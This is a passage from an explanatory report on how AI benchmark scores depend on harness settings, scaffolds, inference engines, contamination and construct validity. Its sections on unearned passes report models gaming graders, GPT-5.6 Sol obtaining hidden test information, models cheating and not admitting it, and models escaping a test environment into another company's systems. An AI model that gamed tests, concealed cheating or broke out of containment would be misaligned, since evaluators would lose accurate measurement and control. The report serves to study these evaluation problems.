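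Verma's book is self-published and has a single author, so its exact figures need independent replication. This result also comes from one small model and five of the 120 possible orders. Epoch AI thinks the prompt usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple tests.

### Output limits

Every harness sets a maximum length for replies. Verma varied only that limit while Qwen3-8B answered the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

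| Output limit in tokens | Replies cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

The step from 256 to 512 tokens is more relevant than the full rise from 0.08% to 93.18%, which is an extreme case because eight tokens leave room for only a few words and nobody would seriously test mathematics that way. A 256-token limit could easily remain in a harness written for short answers, and it would lower this model's measured accuracy by about 40 points.

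The same limit can lower some scores much more than others. In a separate run, Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. With a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used up all the tokens and the score was 8.4%. A comparison at that limit would make the thinking mode look very poor at school mathematics.

The share of replies that reach the token limit shows whether the limit is interfering. Once that share was close to zero, a longer limit made no practical difference. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens in another sweep, the average reply grew only from 290 to 293 tokens and accuracy stayed at about 93%.

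### Tools, scaffolds and computing power

An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15.

The gain from a better scaffold also varies between models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested three sizes of GPT-5.4 on two scaffolds: Terminus-2, which gives a model only a command line, and Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

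| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points |

The full-size model leads mini by 12 points on Terminus-2 but by only 4 on Codex. Someone deciding whether the larger model is worth its price could reach opposite conclusions from the two columns. Mini and nano also swap ranks, but they are about a point apart on each scaffold, a gap that could easily be due to chance on 731 tasks.

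The computer that runs the agent's commands also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six settings for memory and processing limits. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones.

Two effects produced that gain. Raising the limits to three times the benchmark's specification mostly prevented crashes and changed the score by no more than noise would. Above that level, the agent began solving tasks by previously impossible methods, such as installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models install a standard set of packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A strict limit therefore favors models that tend to use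 few resources, a habit an evaluator may or may not want to measure.

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points on such benchmarks unless the configurations are documented and matched. The effect of configuration varies between benchmarks. On SWE-bench, giving the agent five times the memory raised its score by only 1.5 points.

### Providers and inference engines

Many evaluators use open models through companies that host them, called providers. Different providers may run the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and return different results. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs and keeping everything else constant. The Decoder describes a chart of the results in which GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst.

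Faults in the service caused much of this. Some providers rejected requests when they received too many, returned empty replies, or cut replies off before the limit they advertised. In one case, the reasoning-effort setting never reached Amazon's service, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels.

The 40-point range probably overstates the errors in published scores. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the answer wrong, but for the scores on its own benchmarking site it normally keeps retrying until no errors remain. Even then, a reply that is cut short without an error message could go undetected. Epoch AI also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, which is a problem because people most want scores for a model just after its release.

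An evaluator who runs the model on a local machine avoids providers but needs an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and generates the text. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines with a standard reference program. They ran five open models on four benchmarks with the same weights, prompts and type of chip. They set the temperature to 0 and repeated each test with twelve random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices).

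The largest gap was 16.6 points. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, scored 78.47% on GSM8K with the reference program and 61.87% with the Ollama engine. Neither score varied between the twelve seeds. An evaluator who ran the test twelve times using only Ollama would have found no noise and still reported a score far below the reference.

Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of that gap. Ollama penalises a model for repeating tokens, which disrupts long chains of reasoning, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. It also added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, even when set to leave prompts unchanged, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 points.

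Smaller differences remain because engines round and order their calculations differently, which can also happen between two runs on the same engine. Pape and colleagues found no optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores. Across their 20 pairs of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst engine was about 3.3 points, including the effects of the faulty defaults. Most rankings stayed the same when the engine changed. In the reversal they highlight, two models swapped places on GPQA-Diamond, and the new leader was ahead by one question.

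Readers often can't find out which engine produced a score. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers, with manual checks on a sample, and identified 9,018 that ran open models locally. Of the 2,257 that released no code, only 36% named the engine.

### Extracting the answer

Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's replies to GSM8K and applied three rules for extracting the final answer to the identical text:

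| Rule | Marked correct, out of 1,319 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Take the number after a required marker | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Look for phrases such as "answer is", or an equals sign | 720 | 54.59% |

The third rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working. The first two rules are both sensible, but their scores differ by 2.5 points, which is more than many claimed improvements. Taking the last number isn't always safer, because a model may finish with a remark that contains another number.

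Some harnesses score multiple-choice questions by reading the probability that the model assigns to each answer letter at a fixed position in the text, rather than extracting an answer from its reply. Verma found that this method scored Qwen3-14B at 21.1% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, when the prompt format didn't put the letter at the position the harness read. Three compatible methods gave 75.2% to 77.2%. The same kind of mismatch lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral 7B's by only 1.6, so evaluators can't apply one standard correction to every model.

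### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

All the faults so far have an obvious fix once someone notices them. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a harder case because two competent teams disagree about which harness is right. The model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

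OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI staff members attributed much of the low score to the official harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history, in place of deletion, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

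When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses on the same day. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting the history. These are the scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps off the internet, as given in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

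| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores in their columns and come from different levels of effort. The harness made a difference of 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column could be luck, but the gap between the columns is far too large and consistent to be luck.

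News reports compared the 99.9% that OpenAI advertised with Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize argues that a common harness compares models on equal terms and leaves each model to select what to keep in memory. The foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. According to The Decoder, it also wants to exclude the human intelligence used to build a system for one particular task. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

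That experiment is a good reason to distrust harnesses built around particular games, but we can learn little from it about OpenAI's adapter. Developers can preserve reasoning and compact a long conversation for any task, and the adapter worked on games that were not public. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and deploys them that way in its products. The adapter score is therefore better evidence of what a customer can get from Astra.

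OpenAI goes too far, though, when it recommends its own settings for comparing models, because rival models would need equally suitable settings. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, after scoring 30.2% without it. If that harness is as general as OpenAI's adapter, most of Astra's 32-point lead over Opus 5 on the Standard harness reflects how well each model works with a minimal interface. The result would be much weaker evidence for this if Nvidia designed its harness around these games.

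The common harness treats every model the same, but it may disadvantage models that learned to rely on their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize can reasonably measure performance with this harness, as long as readers don't mistake the result for the most a model can do. It now labels and reports the two kinds of score separately, which serves readers better than reporting only one.

### What each remedy can answer

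Holding the settings fixed shows which model does better under those settings and keeps changes in the harness from looking like progress in AI. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, computing environment and token limits it used for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI gave the new set-up a new version number, retested key models and left the older results out of its default graph, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

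Fixed settings can't reveal an interaction. For that, the evaluator has to vary a setting deliberately and test every model at each value. In the cut-off example, A's short replies fit within either limit, so only B's score changes:

| | Short limit | Long limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 84% |
| B | 80% | 86% |
| A's lead | +4 points | −2 points |

By testing both models at both limits, an evaluator can find out whether the ranking depends on the limit. If the evaluator tests only A at one limit and B at the other, they can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the limit. Six settings with two values each give 64 combinations, so evaluators usually have to pick the few settings most likely to affect the results.

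Reporting the range shows how far the conclusion could move under other reasonable settings. The range of the lead, from −2 to +4 points, is more useful here than separate ranges for A and B because it compares the models under the same limit. It isn't a confidence interval, because the settings weren't a random sample, and it depends on which settings the evaluator considers reasonable. Including Verma's eight-token limit would make almost any range too wide to be useful.

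Testing models in more than one scaffold can show that a lead doesn't depend on the scaffold. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a leaderboard for questions about large bodies of code, lists some models twice. GPT-5.4 scores 40.8 in Codex and 36.3 in a simple shared scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.6 scores 33.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 30 in the shared one. GPT-5.4 therefore leads by 7.5 points when each model uses its developer's product and by 6.3 when they share a scaffold. The choice of scaffold doesn't explain the lead, but it may still be noise, because Scale Labs ranks three of those four entries joint second.

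To measure how well each model performs when set up properly, an evaluator needs to tune each one separately with the same budget. For example, the evaluator might try 20 configurations of model A and 20 of model B on one set of questions, then score the best configuration of each on new questions. Trying 50 configurations of A and two of B would give A an unfair advantage, even on new questions.

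Even an equal number of trials may not mean equal effort, because one developer may have spent months adapting its scaffold before the test. Epoch AI also warns that customising the harness for each model can turn into optimising for the benchmark. A buyer who has a week to configure either model would still learn more from the tuned scores than from a common harness, but one who plans to use the default settings should compare the models with those defaults.

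## Contamination and passes that were not earned

Even with a correct answer key and fair settings, a model can get credit for work it didn't do. This happens in three main ways:

- The questions or answers were in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination.
- The model found the answer during the test, for example on a website.
- The model satisfied the grader without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but leaves the bug in place.

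Evaluators need to distinguish these problems because a remedy for one often does nothing for the others. Cutting off internet access stops a model from looking up answers, but it doesn't stop the model from reproducing memorized answers or the grader from accepting bad work. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) offers a useful way to tell finding an answer from fooling a grader, which is to check whether the model's action changed the information it had about the answer or changed how the scorer treated an answer the model had already settled on.

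### What a leak does to the score

Suppose 50 of the 250 questions (20%) were in A's training data with their answers, and A gets all 50 right. Its other 160 correct answers came from the remaining 200 questions, so it scored 80% on those. In general, if a share L of the questions leaked and the model always gets them right,

score on the rest = (score − L) / (1 − L)

For A, that is (0.84 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.80. If the leaked questions were about as hard as the others, A would have got 40 of them right anyway. The leak therefore gave it ten extra correct answers, which is its entire lead over B.

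A leak raises a model's score by L × (1 − c), where L is the fraction of test items leaked and c is the model's accuracy without the leak, so weaker models gain more. A 20% leak adds 10 points to a score that would otherwise be 50%, but only 1 point to a score that would otherwise be 95%.

Models don't always benefit this much. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination levels from 1% to 47% across six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models generally did much better on the contaminated questions in ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday situations), but contamination made little difference on MMLU. If A had got only 45 of its 50 leaked questions right, its score on the rest would have been 82.5%.

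A's confidence interval can't reveal contamination, because the formula counts a remembered answer the same as one that A worked out. Adding questions would only narrow the interval around the wrong value, as with any systematic error. Repeat runs wouldn't help either, because a memorised answer tends to come out the same every time, so a leak can make a score look more reliable.

An evaluator who knew which 50 questions had leaked could drop them and report 80% plus or minus 5.5 points, but identifying the leaked questions is hard.

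### Looking for the leak

Developers usually search their training data for text that matches the benchmark. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes an index of 8-grams (runs of eight consecutive words or word pieces) taken from benchmark questions. The team scanned its training documents for matches with 208 benchmarks and removed the matches for the 18 on which it reports results. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. In a collection of a million documents, that would be 260, enough for a copy of every question on A and B's test.

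Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they check for contamination by searching the web for test questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8% of them because the results contained both much of the question's wording and the exact answer. The flagged questions could have been in a model's training data, but the search can't confirm that they were.

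Text matching also misses reworded questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for what they call semantic duplicates, which have the same content as a test question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in their CodeForces test set (programming contests) and for every problem in MBPP (short Python exercises). When they ran published filters on these duplicates, the best single method removed 6.5% of them.

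The 76% and 100% are hard to interpret. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several such functions. A model that has read them has arguably learned to program. Checking 100 or more candidates per problem also makes false matches more likely. In a validation sample, the judging model mistook up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates for duplicates, and the team had a second model recheck the pairs the first had flagged.

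The training experiments are stronger evidence. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the half the model had not seen. When they mixed in duplicates at roughly the rate they had found in real training data, 4 in 10,000, scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Some of the gain may come from the worked solutions in the training examples, which a stronger model had written. But training on text that was merely similar to the questions barely changed the score. The leakage formula assumes that A earned its 80% on the other 200 questions. If training on leaked questions also helps a model answer the rest of the benchmark, that 80% is too high as well.

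Some benchmark authors add a canary string to their files, a sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the string and filter out the files that contain it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on the benchmark. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, points out that the method depends on developers' cooperation and won't stop one who wants to train on the test. It also fails when somebody copies the questions to another site without the string. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have no canary string.

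*AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same marker in its public files and on every question in its private set. If a model reproduces the marker and its developer never had access to the public files, the private set has leaked. But lack of access is hard to prove when the files are on the public web, so a different marker for each set would be more informative.

Other detectors measure how well a model predicts the exact wording of a question, since it should better predict text it was trained on. *Excess Separability* reports that these methods do little better than chance when the leaked and unleaked questions are otherwise alike. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested ten detectors and found that reinforcement learning after a leak can conceal it. So a clean result from such a detector is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test.

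### Comparing old questions with new ones

An evaluator can avoid searching for leaks by testing the model on questions it can't have seen. The simplest way is to use questions written after the model's training data ends. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) cites a social media post reporting that, on the easiest Codeforces problems, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. That gap is too large to be luck, but the comparison is fair only if the recent problems were equally hard. Questions also stop being new once later models train on them.

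Another approach is to rewrite existing questions, such as by changing the names and numbers in a word problem. A model that has memorised the original answer should do worse on the new version. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the changes before scoring and reporting both scores with intervals. A drop is some evidence of memorisation, but the rewriting may have made the questions harder or less clear. A model trained on hundreds of similar problems may do well on both versions.

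In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for models that improve when the question is damaged. They gave 12 models 100 multiple-choice questions. One copy of the model, the router, read the question and passed it on to another copy, the worker, which had to answer without seeing the original. In the clean condition, one router passed on the question as fully as it could. In the noisy conditions, one to nine routers each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and the worker received all their versions together.

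Song and colleagues reasoned that damaging the questions shouldn't consistently help a model that is working out the answers. Yet five of the 12 models beat their clean score with one noisy router, and ten did with eight noisy routers. One model gained 26 points in one noisy condition. The researchers concluded that fragments of the questions had reactivated memories of the benchmark.

The models may well have seen the questions, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Its results would look much the same if they hadn't, because the clean condition had one router and the noisy conditions had up to nine. Nine damaged copies can together restore the whole question, and they also give the worker nine wordings to consider. The fair comparison is one clean router against one noisy one, and there the damage lowered accuracy. Across all the models, 150 answers changed from right to wrong and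 112 from wrong to right. Each model's single clean score was also the baseline for all nine comparisons, so a baseline that was low by chance could produce nine apparent gains. A better control would be nine routers that all passed on the full question.

### GSM1k and the problem of difficulty

The best-known fresh test set is GSM1k, which *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes. The team built it at Scale AI to find out whether models had memorised GSM8K. People wrote the new problems without help from any language model, working from three GSM8K examples at a time. The team matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K, and 1,205 of the 2,108 problems passed its checks.

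A drop on new questions means little if they are harder, so the team tested that in several ways:

- Annotators saw five problems, one of them new, and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new ones may be slightly easier.
- Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets. Both were weak at mathematics, so this check could have missed a difference that matters to stronger models.

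Scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. With sets of this size and scores around 80%, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3 points either way, which is too small to explain the largest drops. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's text also tended to show larger drops, as expected from a leak, though the relationship was moderate.

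The leading models could have seen GSM8K and still produced these results. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. They think it is more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. The leakage formula supports this, since a model with 95% accuracy gains only 1 point from a 20% leak. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop doesn't mean that a model can only recite.

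Zhang and colleagues caution that the two sets are very similar but not identically distributed. Testing a second model can help show whether the new questions are harder. Suppose model A scores 84% on the old 250 questions and 74% on 250 new ones. If a model that can't have seen either set falls from 70% to 61%, the new questions are probably harder, which explains most of A's 10-point drop. If the other model stays at 70%, a leak becomes much more plausible. Even then, the developer may have picked the version of A that happened to do best on the old questions, which would also produce a drop.

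For new benchmarks, *Excess Separability* recommends setting aside a random part of the questions before publishing the rest. Random selection makes the two parts equally hard apart from chance, so this takes less work than recreating the original difficulty years later.

### Finding the answer during the test

An agent with web access can find answers to questions that were never in its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that search the web and read pages before answering. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the main agent tested came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions and got more than 95% of those right.

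The effect on scores is harder to estimate. Wang and colleagues put it at up to 4%, on a set of only 149 biology and chemistry questions. They compare questions with and without a leak, and assume that the two groups are equally hard. Their MedMCQA results cast doubt on that assumption. The agent scored 86.1% when its searches turned up sites associated with benchmarks and 90.2% when they didn't. The agent probably searches for longer on hard questions and so finds more of these sites.

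Scale AI had earlier found that search agents located the benchmark, with answers, on the hosting site Hugging Face for about 3% of questions. Blocking the site cut accuracy on those questions by about 15%, according to *Search-capable AI agents may cheat on benchmark tests*. The overall score would have changed by less than half a point.

An agent can sometimes find the answer without using the web. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found that agents had discovered the solution to one security task in a settings file left in the test environment. On software repair tasks, the project's version history may contain the fix that programmers eventually made.

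### Passing without doing the task

CAISI calls a solution "grader gaming" when it satisfies the automatic scorer but not the person who set the task. When CAISI searched older test records, it found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 software repair tasks this way, which added 1 point to its score. Such successes were fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. CAISI also describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, so any pass was unearned. Some leading models cheated in most cases.

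By mid-2026 the effect was large enough to make one prominent measurement unusable. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a 50% time horizon for each one. A two-hour horizon means that the model would complete a task that takes a skilled person two hours about half the time. It doesn't mean that the model can run for two hours. METR estimates the horizon by giving the model tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its success rate.

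In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. Its definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. In some runs Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

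| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of what Sol can do. Counting every cheating run as a failure underestimates Sol if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly, and overestimates it if METR missed some of the cheating. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out inflates the estimate if a model cheats most on tasks it can't otherwise solve, which may well be the case. Leaving them out also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

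Each interval covers only the random error under one counting rule. The interval for the usual method, 5 to 40 hours, includes neither of the other estimates. METR instead relied on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far beyond existing models at software and research tasks. This evidence was only partly independent of the developer.

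The counting rule affects a percentage score much less than the time horizon, which depends heavily on a small number of very long tasks. If 15 of A's 210 passes involved cheating, A scores 78% when those runs count as failures, 83% when they are excluded and 84% when they count as successes. The choice still determines whether A scores above B's 80%.

Sol isn't an isolated case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its security tests. More capable models did not clearly try more often. AISI regards its counts as lower bounds because the model it used to detect cheating may have missed some attempts.

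### What the remedies can and can't do

Keeping the questions private prevents them from leaking into training data, but Angulo and colleagues argue that leakage is only one of five ways a score can become inflated. A private medical question may come from a published case report that was in the model's training data. A question that asks for a prediction becomes a memory test if the training data include the outcome. The model may also have been trained on many questions of the same pattern, or may find the answer during the test. A model that remembers the case report has earned its mark if the test is meant to measure medical knowledge, but not if it is meant to measure diagnosis from unfamiliar evidence.

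Private questions also reach the developer whenever an evaluator tests a model that runs on the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues thought companies typically don't train on such data, but held back some extra problems in case some did.

In July 2026, NIST began the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on withheld data. According to the road map (NIST, 2026), NIST acts as a neutral host between volunteer data providers, who contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and volunteer model providers, who submit models for testing. NIST plans to publish every score with a measure of uncertainty and eventually to offer hundreds of tests. At launch, AITE had three tests, on image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from only one model, so it couldn't yet compare models. Withheld data can protect a score from contamination without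 making the test representative, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

Restricting internet access makes it harder for models to look up answers. CAISI decided to run its coding evaluations fully offline, and to allow software installation and a list of approved sites in its security evaluations. But people use the internet for such work, so an offline test may underestimate what a model can do in practice. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems.

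Reviewing transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, can catch both looked-up answers and grader gaming. CAISI uses several language models to flag suspicious runs and people to check them. The reviewing models did better when they were given the intended solution and examples of what to look for. Asking the tested model whether it cheated is a poor substitute, because AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Transcripts aren't always reliable either. Angulo and colleagues note that investigators found altered ones after the July breakout. And when a model remembers an answer from training, the transcript may show no sign of it.

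The main drawback of private tests is that outsiders can't check the questions for wrong answer keys or for tests that reject correct work, such as those OpenAI's audit found in SWE-bench Verified. The problem is worse when the developer owns the test. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark without disclosing what the benchmark contained or how it was vetted. Such a test may be free of leaks, but readers have to trust the company on that and on everything else about it.

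Delayed publication lets outsiders check old results, though only after people have acted on them. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if open models reached 95%. CAISI suggests sharing transcripts for a representative part of a test and withholding the rest. A random split would work well. If outsiders found wrong answer keys for 4% of the public questions, they could expect about the same rate among the private ones, even though they couldn't tell which.

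## Whether a benchmark measures what its name says

A private test with a correct answer key and no unearned passes can still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a benchmark called "legal reasoning" has 250 questions that no model has seen, each asking for the year a law came into force. The answer key is correct, and A scores 84% on every run. That score is reliable, but it measures memory for dates and is almost no evidence of how well A reasons about law.

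Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability or tendency the benchmark is named for. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence in a person or "reasoning" in a model, so a test has to use tasks that stand in for it. The broader the name, the more those tasks have to represent. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) argued that no finite set of tasks can measure "language understanding" or "visual understanding" in general, because every benchmark is tied to particular data and a particular context. The paper accepted that benchmarks are useful and objected only to presenting them as measures of general ability.

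### What benchmark papers offer as evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often the people who build benchmarks argue for their validity. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for language model benchmarks narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

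| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

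The 53.4% counts any paper that offered evidence, however weak. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Even with these limitations, the share reported as 16% is probably less than half.

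Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Some cover problems from earlier sections, such as contamination, reused data and missing statistics. The ones most specific to construct validity ask benchmark builders to:

- define what they want to measure, including what they leave out
- keep unrelated skills, such as following a strict output format, from affecting the score
- choose tasks that represent the whole range
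- study the models' mistakes, to see whether they are failures of the intended ability
- explain why success on the tasks supports a claim about that ability

The American mathematics exam AIME, for example, uses an unrepresentative range of numbers. Students take it without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles problems with larger numbers.

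Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They are less satisfied with it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

### Tests that should agree and tests that should differ

An evaluator can check whether a benchmark measures what its name says by running many models on several benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Benchmarks for the same trait should rank the models similarly (convergent validity), and benchmarks for different traits should rank them differently (discriminant validity). In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out a method for checking both.

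Here are invented correlations between the model rankings from four benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, 0 means that the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

| | Reasoning 2 | Fairness 1 | Fairness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning 1 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning 2 | | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Fairness 1 | | | 0.25 |

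The two reasoning tests correlate well with each other, but the two fairness tests correlate at only 0.25. Fairness 2 also correlates so well with the reasoning tests that anyone who saw the numbers without the names would probably call it a third reasoning test. Fairness 1 isn't necessarily a good test of fairness, because it may measure something else that the other three tests don't.

Agreement can also come from a shared method. If both reasoning tests are multiple choice, a model that is good at eliminating unlikely options will do well on both. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring each trait by several methods and using each method for several traits, so that the effect of the trait can be separated from the effect of the method.

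### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge, refusal or bias, then ran 53 models from 31 families on up to 1,000 questions per benchmark. They dropped four benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar and four because answer formatting distorted the rankings, leaving 48.

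Capability benchmarks with the same label generally ranked models similarly but, except for summarisation, those with different labels often agreed just as closely. So a model's rank on a knowledge test predicted its rank on a reasoning test about as well as its rank on another reasoning test did.

Many of the safety benchmarks did not correlate well with others meant to measure the same thing. Correlations between two benchmarks of refusal, of bias or of "safety detection" (recognising unsafe content) were often close to zero or negative. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind.

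The team repeated the comparison with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted held-out answers twice, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. Separate abilities should help only if the benchmarks measure different things. The team scored the predictions by the probability that they rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised this probability by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks that share a label and 0.032 for such pairs of safety benchmarks. The gain for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test was 0.011, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning tests.

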